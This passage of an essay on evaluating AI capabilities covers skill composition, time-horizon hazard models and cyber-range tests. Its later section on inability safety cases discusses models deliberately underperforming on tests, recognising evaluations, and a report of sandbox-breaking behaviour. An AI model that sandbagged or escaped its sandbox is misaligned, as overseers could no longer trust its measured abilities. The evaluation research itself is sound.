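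A more basic reason not to read a factor as an ability of one particular model is that factors describe how models differ from one another. They may leave out much of what a model needs for a task. If every model in a sample can write a grammatical email, scores on that skill don't vary and factor analysis finds no factor for it, even though an agent that lost the skill could no longer run a shop.

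ADeLe avoids this by fixing its scales beforehand and fitting each model separately, but its list of abilities may be incomplete. In the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the ADeLe paper says the approach is based on the assumption that a universal set of cognitive abilities exists and that the literature on people, animals and machines already covers it well. The post also lists planning and execution, both of which a shop agent needs every day, as abilities still to be added.

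### Forecasting from one general score

The simplest profile has only one number. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used such a number to predict how well future agents would do on three benchmarks. The researchers chose the method after testing six on past results from 38 models. It has two steps:

1. A straight line predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer.
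2. An S-shaped curve predicts the benchmark score from the Elo rating.

In February 2025, this gave the following forecasts for the best agents of January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best available scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

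Anyone checking these forecasts against early 2026 scores has to compare each column separately. An 80 percent score on SWE-bench Verified would be far above the forecast for an agent with a simple scaffold but below the forecast for one with the best available scaffold. Either step of the forecast could also introduce an error. If the Elo ratings were as predicted but the benchmark scores were higher, the relationship between chat users' preferences and software ability has changed. If the ratings were higher than predicted, general progress was faster than the straight-line trend.

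Apollo Research expected its forecasts to err on the low side. Nearly all the models used to make them came from before developers began to rely on long reasoning at the time of answering, and some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative for that reason. Some forecasts are also so uncertain that they are hard to prove wrong. For example, the central estimate for when models would reach expert level on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

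The objection to factor analysis also applies to the second step, because the curve describes a population of models. Two models with equal Elo ratings get the same forecast, even if one was trained mainly for conversation and the other for software.

### Estimating a capability from its neighbours

Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, assume that a model scores similarly on capabilities with similar descriptions, instead of using a list of abilities. A language model, o4-mini, divided mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities, and wrote and checked 8,529 problems to test them. The researchers reviewed 180 of the problems by hand and agreed with the automatic check on 165.

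Another model turned each capability's description into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to place all 78 capabilities on a flat map, with similar ones close together. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates the score at any point on the map from the scores at tested points. Nearby tested points count for more, and the estimate becomes less certain farther from tested points.

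The researchers set aside half of the capabilities to check the estimates. They tested two capabilities chosen at random from the other half, then let the method choose what to test next. They compared choosing the capability with the most uncertain estimate against choosing the one that would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. When they tested o3-mini, both rules reduced the errors on the held-out capabilities at a similar pace, and the second reduced the uncertainty faster.

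This method can save many tests within one field, but it works poorly for composed claims because two descriptions can be similar even when one task contains the other. A description of "run an online shop" would probably be similar to descriptions of renting servers, deploying websites and connecting payments, so the method would score the whole task close to the average of its parts. For the shop agent, the success rates of the four steps average 0.90 but multiply to about 0.65.

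### When a finite set of tests is enough

Each of these methods predicts performance on untested tasks by assuming something about how they relate to the tested ones. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when such predictions can come with a guarantee. They define a capability as any summary of how a model responds across a whole family of tasks, such as its average error on each task or its worst average error on any of them. The family may be infinite. An evaluation generalises if, after finitely many tests, its estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model is tested.

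An evaluator may want to know a shop agent's average error rate for each of m groups of customers, where each group has its own mix of requests. If no two groups ever send the same request, testing the agent on one group's requests gives no information about its error rate for the others, so the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m.

If the groups send the same requests in different proportions, the evaluator can draw test requests from one common mix and reweight the results by importance sampling, so that a request twice as common among students as in the mix counts double for students. The number of tests needed is then at most on the order of

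(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

V measures how far the groups are from the best common mix. For each group, we calculate the average of (p/q)² over the common mix, minus 1, where p is how common a request is in the group and q is how common it is in the mix. V is the largest of these values across the groups. If each group sends half of all possible requests, each equally often, and the common mix contains all requests equally, then p/q is always 2 or 0. The average of (p/q)² is 2, so V is at most 1. In this case, with δ = 0.05, going from 10 groups to 1,000 less than doubles the bound, whereas testing each group separately would take a hundred times as many tests.

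Reweighting works for any model, but the evaluator has to know how often each request appears in every group, and the shared mix has to include every request that matters. Reweighting can't correct for something the tests leave out entirely. For a combination of demands that no test has covered, ADeLe's prediction depends on the assumption that the pattern continues.

Claims about every single case are much harder. Suppose the shop sells 40 products and a basket holds at most one of each, which makes 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible baskets. The evaluator wants to estimate, to within 1,000, how many of them the agent prices wrongly. Suppose also that one agent is perfect and another fails only on 2,001 consecutive baskets at a random place in a numbered list. An evaluator who tests 137 million baskets will miss all 2,001 at least three-quarters of the time. Both agents then pass every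 test, so any estimate is off by more than 1,000 for one of them. Wu and colleagues prove that no choice of tests avoids this problem, even if the evaluator knows that a fairly small circuit could produce the agent's answers.

Knowing more about the model can make even such a claim easy to test. Suppose the evaluator knows that the model uses some fixed set of products and reports whether a basket contains an odd or even number of them. A model with the wrong set is wrong on exactly half of all baskets, so ten random tests have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing the error. Nobody knows anything like this about a large language model. But claims that a model *could* do a task are usually easier to test, because they require only a success rate.

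### Skills that have to work together

Two tasks with the same demand levels get the same prediction from a profile, whether the formula is compensatory or conjunctive. Suppose two jobs in the shop each demand level 4 in both programming and understanding people. In one, the agent fixes a fault in the website and then answers an unrelated complaint. In the other, a confused customer describes something odd on the payment page, and the agent must work out from the description which part of the code is wrong. Only the second job requires the agent to use one skill to direct the other, and the demand levels don't reflect this.

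ADeLe rates how long a task takes, which accounts for some of the extra difficulty of large tasks. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though none of them requires more arithmetic skill. But the scale doesn't record whether the parts of a task depend on each other. Zhou and colleagues also used only questions whose answers software could check, which excluded tasks with long answers or several valid ones. Opening a shop is such a task, so predicting how a model would do at it means going well beyond the data.

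Evaluators could test for this problem with pairs of tasks that have equal demand levels, where one task uses the skills separately and the other requires using them together. If models succeed less often on the combined tasks, the profile needs another scale, or evaluators need to test the combination directly.

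## Whether skills shown separately combine in one task

Researchers have tested how well models combine skills on questions that take two to five steps and on tasks that would take a person many hours. Short questions make it easier to see why a combination fails, because researchers can measure every step.

### Two-step questions

Suppose a customer in Porto orders from the shop and the agent has to charge the standard rate of value-added tax. It needs to know that Porto is in Portugal and that the Portuguese rate is 23 percent. A model may answer both questions correctly when someone asks them separately, yet give the wrong rate for Porto. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong among those whose single steps it gets right:

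gap = P(combined answer wrong | both single answers right).

In the GPT-3 models, the gap stayed near 40 percent as the models grew. Letting a model write out the intermediate answer before the final one narrows the gap. Current models routinely do this, so the GPT-3 figure is weak evidence of the size of their gap.

A gap above zero doesn't always mean that a model is bad at combining. Suppose a model answers each single question correctly 90 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. It will get both steps of a combined question right only 81 percent of the time, so the measured gap will be 19 percent even if it combines its answers perfectly. To find out whether combining causes additional failures, an evaluator has to compare the success rate on the combined question with the product of the success rates on the steps.

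### Training on single steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, made this comparison for chains of up to five steps to settle a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model generates several answers to a question, software checks them, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. Some researchers, including Yuan and colleagues (2025), think this training gives models new skills, such as applying one learned function to the result of another. Others, including Yue and colleagues (2025), think it only brings out what a model could already do. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, trained models did better than the originals when each had a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many.

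Wang and colleagues used four systems of symbols with unfamiliar rules, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, from a = 0 to g = 6, and each expression is a move forward or back. FWD (ad) is 3 steps forward and BACK (ef) is 33 steps back, so together they make BACK (ec), which is 30 steps back. The other systems used letters on three rotors, knitting instructions that cancel each other out, and the moves of a Rubik's Cube.

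The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 questions that each took one operation. They tested the models on 800 questions that each took two to five operations, sampling 128 answers per question. They also tested each step separately by giving the model the correct result of the previous step, much as the milestone method does.

Before training, the models failed some of the longer questions in all 128 attempts. After training on single operations alone, they succeeded at least 12.5 percent of the time on 22.6 percent of those questions, and their average success rate on that 22.6 percent was about 60 percent.

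Improvement on individual steps can look like the sudden arrival of a new skill when a task chains those steps together, because the probabilities of success multiply. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time completes five in a row with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If training raises the rate per step to 70 percent, the model completes all five about 17 percent of the time. The rate per step has grown by a factor of 2.3, and the rate for the whole chain by a factor of 69.

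Wang and colleagues call it a new capability because they treat a question as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. But a model with a success rate of 0.24 percent would fail all 128 attempts about 73 percent of the time, and would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91 percent of the time. So whether the capability is new depends partly on how many attempts the model gets. The untrained model could solve such a question within 1,000 attempts, and the trained one within about 16.

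For the Qwen models and the trained models, the product of the step rates correlated well with success on the whole question (0.69 to 0.96). This is good evidence that weak steps caused many of the failures. It doesn't rule out that combining the steps caused further failures, because the correlation would still be perfect if every chain succeeded exactly half as often as the product predicted. The questions also listed the operations in order, so no model had to work out a plan.

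The training improved the Llama and Gemma models a lot on operations they had been weak at, but made them noticeably worse at some they had already mastered. The Qwen models lost little. An evaluator who trains a model on its weakest component should therefore retest the others before claiming that the model has them all.

If a model fails a whole task every time but gets each step right in some attempts, its failures are weak evidence that it couldn't soon do the task. These models needed only 100 rounds of training, none of it on combined questions.

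### A small model that could not assemble an answer

*Decompose, Don't Expand* tested nine models on plain-language requests to edit a 3D scene. For each request, a model had to pick the right objects, choose an operation and fill in its values, then write all of this as one command. The difficulty was in producing a usable answer at all. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, produced no readable command in 51 of 88 test cases.

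The experimenter then had ordinary software pick the objects and the operation wherever fixed rules could, and left the rest to the model. After this change, the small model no longer produced unreadable commands.

| Model | Score on the undivided task | Score after the division |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 77% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 90% |

The software picked the objects in 31 of 32 commands and the operation in 31 of 32, so the fairest evidence about combining skills comes from the values, which the model always had to fill in itself. The small model filled them in correctly in 68 percent of cases when it had to write the whole command and in 86 percent when the software supplied the rest, a difference of about four cases out of 22.

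For the larger models, dividing the task made the choice of operation less accurate. Six of the nine models chose the right operation in 95 to 100 percent of cases when they handled the whole request, but the software's fixed rules chose it in only 86 percent. A model that sees the whole request can use context that a rule for one part ignores.

In the undivided task, Claude Fable 5.1 also did better on requests that combined skills than on requests that tested one of those skills. It succeeded on 11 of 13 requests that required several operations, but on only 15 of 22 that tested whether it could pick the right objects. Editing commands also require picking objects, so the objects in the 22 cases were probably harder to identify. Test designers often make a single-skill test difficult, and a real task may never require that much of the skill.

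### A constant rate of failure

For tasks that take hours, evaluators rarely have a success rate for every step, but they do have success rates for tasks of many different lengths, which METR summarises as a time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that connects success on steps to success on tasks of different lengths. It assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The minutes measure how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent takes.

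Let S(t) be the success rate on tasks of length t. Under this assumption, a task of length a + b is the same as a task of length a followed by one of length b:

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b).

Doubling the length therefore squares the success rate. If T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

T works like the half-life of a radioactive material. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, set 2^(−t/T) equal to 0.8 and solve, which gives t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 T. For an agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks, the model predicts these lengths:

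| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours would succeed at opening an online shop 25 percent of the time, if that job would take a person 16 hours. Ord suggests that this is why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work in a row.

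The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, treating the steps as independent and equally likely to fail. It doesn't account for handovers, for repairing a mistake or for a plan that determines whether the whole run succeeds. If the model were accurate, evaluators could predict success on long tasks from success on short ones without knowing what the steps were.

### What the time-horizon data show

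Ord compared the model with METR's results on 170 tasks and found that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which under the model implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Other measurements also show shorter 80 percent horizons than the constant-rate model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio is 0.18, whereas the constant-rate model predicts 0.32, which would put the 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR study that introduced time horizons, reports that 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than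 50 percent ones, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. Success falls more gradually with task length than an exponential curve does, so agents fail more short tasks than the constant-rate model predicts and complete more of the very long ones.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to describe how the failure rate changes:

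S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

But the same curve appears if the failure rate is constant within each task and some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its overall success rate, the average of the two exponential curves, falls to 80 percent at 37 minutes and to 50 percent at 2 hours 25 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.26, close to the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The overall failure rate declines because the long tasks the agent completes are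 mostly those with the eight-hour half-life. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

GPT-5's chance of success varies widely even among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks, rather than the roughly two-thirds observed.

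Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed for a nonlinear relationship between the two. On 228 tasks and 26 models, the difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, an agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 98 percent of two-minute tasks and 71 percent of 30-minute ones, so the flat stretch is hard to explain under that assumption. The tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

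These data are too limited to measure the strongest models precisely. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. With so much uncertainty in the 50 percent horizon, a ratio of 0.32 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.18. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

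### Running the same task twice

Testing more tasks would not be enough to show whether the failure rate changes within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose true k is 0.6 or any higher value, because differences between tasks can make a constant or even rising failure rate look like a falling one.

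Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, the agent should succeed in two separate runs of a one-hour task as often as it completes a single two-hour task from the same mix of easy and hard ones. If the rate falls during a task, the two-hour task is easier than the two runs, because failure is less likely in its second hour than in its first. If the rate rises, the two-hour task is harder.

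Let Z be the difficulty of a particular task, measured so that the chance of completing it is exp(−Z t^k). The chance that two independent runs both succeed is

exp(−Z t^k)² = exp(−2Z t^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t)^k).

So two runs at length t are as likely to both succeed as one run is to succeed at length 2^(1/k) × t. This holds for every difficulty Z, so it also holds for the average over all tasks if short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties. An evaluator can plot how often one run succeeds and how often two runs both succeed against task length, then work out k from the horizontal distance between the curves.

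Zhao did this with METR's published runs. No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely in the range that implies a falling failure rate. For the leading models in METR's newer dataset, the median estimate of 1/k was about 0.52. Since 2^0.52 is about 1.43, two successful runs of a one-hour task were as likely as one success on a task of 1.43 hours, or 86 minutes, and more likely than one success on a two-hour task.

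This suggests that one long task is harder than two short ones with the same total length, but the result isn't robust. In METR's older dataset, the intervals for all five leading models indicated a rising failure rate. In the newer one, the intervals for nine of ten models did so in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

Even a well-established result would have two possible explanations. Agents' mistakes may accumulate during a task, or long tasks may be harder for AI than you would expect from the extra time humans need. These are hard to separate in METR's data because its two-hour tasks are not continuations of its one-hour tasks. To separate them, Zhao proposes stopping one task at several points, running each version repeatedly, and inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

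### Errors that accumulate and errors that get fixed

People seem to do better on long tasks than they would if their failure rate were constant. In METR's data, they completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 percent of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25 percent, but he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when he should square it. The correct figure is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4 percent, so the gap is much larger than he thought. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The curve also averages people of different ability, which would make success fall more slowly with task length even without error correction.

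A little correction goes a long way. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at a constant rate, each of which would ruin the task, but notices and repairs a share c of them in time. Its failure rate is then 1 − c times what it was, so the length of task it completes half the time grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − c).

If we ignore the time spent on repairs, an agent that catches half its mistakes can do tasks twice as long as one that catches none, and an agent that catches 90 percent can do tasks ten times as long. Separate tests of short steps may miss most of this benefit, because they often end before a mistake has any visible effect.

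Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. Both models struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information. The damage a mistake does also varies. Jin and colleagues' agents solved far fewer bugs when they had to build on their own earlier fixes, but most of the supposed first mistakes in Shen and colleagues' runs didn't lower the chance of success.

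An agent running the shop might fix every failed payment within a minute because each one produces an error message, but charge the wrong tax for 30 days because the receipts look normal.

### Two simulated attacks

AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* describes a direct test of a long task. AISI built two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks on which an agent attempts a complete attack, and ran seven models on them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Both networks are small and have no active defenders.

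Models first completed The Last Ones in spring 2026. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which summarizes AISI's findings, gives the average progress of the two best models at the time. Mythos Preview, which finished in 3 of 10 attempts, completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished.

These averages make it possible to check whether agents were equally likely to fail at every step. If an agent passes each step with probability q and stops at its first failure, it completes q + q² + … + q³² steps on average and finishes all 32 with probability q³².

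| Model | Average steps completed | Predicted to finish | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Kimi K3 also finished less often than its average progress implies. In NIST's ten runs on a 32-step simulation, it averaged 17 steps, which would imply finishing about 25 percent of the time, but it finished only once. The shortfall for any one model could be chance, but all three models had one. The most likely reason is that a few steps late in the attack are much harder than the rest. If so, an agent that passes two-thirds of the steps on average may be less than two-thirds of the way to having the capability.

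By May, the results had improved. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. To finish a 32-step sequence 30 percent of the time, an agent has to pass each step and its handover 96.3 percent of the time on average. To finish 60 percent of the time, it has to pass each one 98.4 percent of the time, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step doubles the completion rate.

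Models' scores on AISI's separate suite of narrower tasks, each about finding and exploiting a particular weakness, roughly matched their order on the ranges. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview had a success rate of 68.6 percent on the harder tasks, about the same as GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 percent. The two models with the highest scores were also the first to finish a range.

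Scores on separate puzzles are a poor guide to the completion rate for the whole range. Treating 68.6 percent as the success rate for each of 32 steps gives 0.686³², or about 1 in 170,000, but Mythos Preview finished 3 times in 10. The actual rate was far higher because most steps of the range are probably easier than an expert-level puzzle, and an agent that fails at a step can try again within the same run.

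Predicting from the longest separate tasks gives the opposite error. AISI has six narrow tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If the failure rate were constant, a model that finished a 20-hour range 60 percent of the time would finish an eight-hour task 81 percent of the time, and one that finished the range 30 percent of the time would finish the eight-hour task 62 percent of the time. Both models did much better than that on the separate tasks, so extending those results to 20 hours would have overestimated how often they finished the range. There were only six tasks and ten attempts, and the tasks differ in kind as well as length. Still, a long task that uses one skill throughout may be easier than one that keeps switching between skills.

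### What helps skills combine

Reliable components matter most when a task has many steps, but two models with equal scores on the parts can still complete the whole task at different rates. One reason is that they may differ in how reliably they hand over from one step to the next. If each of the 31 handovers in a 32-step task works 99 percent of the time, all of them work in 73 percent of runs. If each works 95 percent of the time, all of them work in 20 percent of runs.

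An agent also has to detect its own errors, which is easiest when the environment reports them. METR's tasks have clear criteria that software can check, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Its November update included tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that combines skills well on checkable work therefore may not do so on a task like choosing what the shop should sell.

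There is less evidence on planning, because many experiments supply the plan. Wang and colleagues' questions listed the operations in order, and the software in *Decompose, Don't Expand* determined how to split each request. METR excludes tasks that anyone could split into independent pieces. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A long task, by its definition, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that someone can understand only if they remember what they have already tried. Success on separate one-hour problems is weak evidence of whether an agent can keep track of earlier attempts in this way.

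Finally, the agent needs enough tokens to finish the task. GPT-5.5 failed to complete only one long task consistently. It failed that task only under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and succeeded in every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that more would probably still have helped, especially with the newest models.

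## Arguing that a model could not do something

Evidence that skills combine helps an evaluator show that a model could do a whole task. For dangerous tasks, a developer preparing to release a model usually wants to show the opposite, that the model could not do them even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument. They consider it the simplest and best understood argument for safety, and wrote that developers largely relied on it at the time. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop the model (a control argument), or that the model could cause the harm but consistently won't (a trustworthiness argument).

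One working route is enough for "could". For "could not", the evaluator has to close every route:

1. List the ways in which the harm could happen.
2. For each way, choose a proxy task that is safe to test and that the model would have to be able to do.
3. Show that the model fails these tasks under strong elicitation.
4. Argue that this will stay true for as long as people can use the model.

Write H for "the model could cause the harm", Rᵢ for "the i-th way on the list is open to the model", and Qᵢ for "the model can do the i-th proxy task". The first three steps supply these premises:

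- H → (R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ)
- Rᵢ → Qᵢ, for every i
- not Qᵢ, for every i

If H were true, at least one way would be open, and the model could do the proxy task for that way. But the model can't do any of the proxy tasks, so H is false. This reasoning is valid, so any doubt about the conclusion must be doubt about a premise.

### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues developed this kind of argument for cyber risk. Their top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which they split into claims about conventional and novel attacks. A developer can list conventional attacks and test whether the model helps with them. Because novel attacks can't be listed in advance, the developer has to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and be ready to take the model offline. The developer can't do that last step once the model's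 weights are public, because other people have copies.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model raises a person without technical expertise to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest of the unacceptable risk models. If the AI model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

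The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a test system to retrieve a hidden string. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search. The claim holds if a non-expert with the model's help still does worse than an apprentice without it. The developer may also have to test the model as an agent, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that works better than a person chatting with the model.

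Each step needs its own evidence, and Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The risk models include the easiest serious attacks | Threat research, outside review | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| A model that fails the challenges is no real help to the attacker | Experiments with people, expert judgement | Developers have an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on |
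| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Records of elicitation, fine-tuning results | Some attackers have better methods or private training data |
| The developer will catch new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring, a revision procedure, an emergency plan | Harm may come faster than the response, and withdrawing a product is costly |

A developer who breaks a claim into parts must also claim that the list of parts is complete. Goemans and colleagues assume some of these completeness claims without giving evidence. One is that a test can miss a capability only because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed.

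In 2024, some researchers thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately underperform. Developers now have more reason to check. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. A model has to recognise a test before it can fail it on purpose, though voicing suspicion doesn't show that a model is underperforming.

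### Does every route need the proxy?

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute question the premises Rᵢ → Qᵢ. They argue that failure at a proxy task supports an inability argument only if success at the proxy is necessary for the dangerous task. The argument would fail if a model could do the dangerous task by an unforeseen route without succeeding at the proxy, like the hosted platform in the shop example.

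Evaluators can reply that no single proxy has to be necessary, as long as the proxies together cover every route. On the capability map for the shop, every route needs either the hosted platform or a rented server. Neither skill is necessary by itself, but an agent that can't use either one can't run the shop. The argument still depends on the map being complete.

Evaluators can also limit the claim to misuse by people, so that they have to find only the routes those people could find. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators may be able to do this, at least for attackers with fewer resources than their own. They see no way to justify claiming it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes no person has thought of and may not need the skills people would need.

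Goemans and colleagues partly address this by relying on the easiest attacks, which covers unlisted routes as long as they are harder than the listed ones. But the order of difficulty comes from people, and the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. A model that fails at an attack people find easy might still succeed at one they find hard.

A failed proxy can also be good evidence without being proof. Suppose that before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model could do a dangerous task. A model that could do it would fail the proxy 10 percent of the time, and a model that couldn't would fail it 95 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it could do the task drops to

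(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6 percent.

If half of the models that could do the task would fail the proxy because they would use a route the evaluator didn't foresee, the chance drops only to about 12 percent. The evaluator needs some reason to think that capable models rarely fail the proxy, but doesn't have to show that they never do. Results from past models that did the whole task could provide that reason, but for the most dangerous tasks there may be no such models.

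In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 percent of one type of software weakness in an early benchmark. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71 percent in one attempt and 100 percent in several. They also warn that a model that narrowly fails every component test might learn the missing skills from material it reads during the task.

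These are good reasons to distrust narrow failures and tests with weak elicitation. For misuse, though, evaluators need only an upper bound on what likely misusers could get out of the model, and Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators could in principle assess this. To do so, they need an advantage over misusers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Evaluators lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights.

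### How doubt adds up

An inability argument can have many premises, each of which is fairly certain, and still leave its conclusion in doubt. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved a theorem about this. Call 1 minus a statement's probability its doubt, u. If premises P₁ to Pₙ logically imply a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ).

Because the premises together imply C, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. As with the failed steps of a run, the probability of at least one false premise is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false.

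Suppose an evaluator argues that an agent couldn't run the shop because it failed three tests, one for each route on the map: setting up a hosted platform, writing payment code, and hiring a freelancer. For each route, the evaluator has to claim that the route requires the skill, that the test measures the skill, and that the elicitation was adequate. The evaluator also has to claim that there are no other routes, which makes ten premises in total. If the evaluator is 95 percent confident in each, the probability that all ten are true could be as low as 50 percent, so the argument guarantees only 50 percent confidence in the conclusion. If the premises are independent, that probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

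The argument would be much stronger if the evaluator tested upkeep, which every route on the map requires. If the agent failed, the argument would need only four premises: there are no other routes, all the routes require upkeep, the test measures it, and the elicitation was adequate. An evaluator who is 95 percent confident in each premise can be at least 80 percent confident in the conclusion. A proxy that all the routes share therefore supports the argument better than several proxies that each rule out one route.

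These figures are lower limits. If the doubts all have the same cause, such as a possible fault in the scaffold, the probability that all ten premises are true could be as high as 95 percent. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, for example if the evaluator missed a route but the agent can't take that route either.

### Putting a number on confidence

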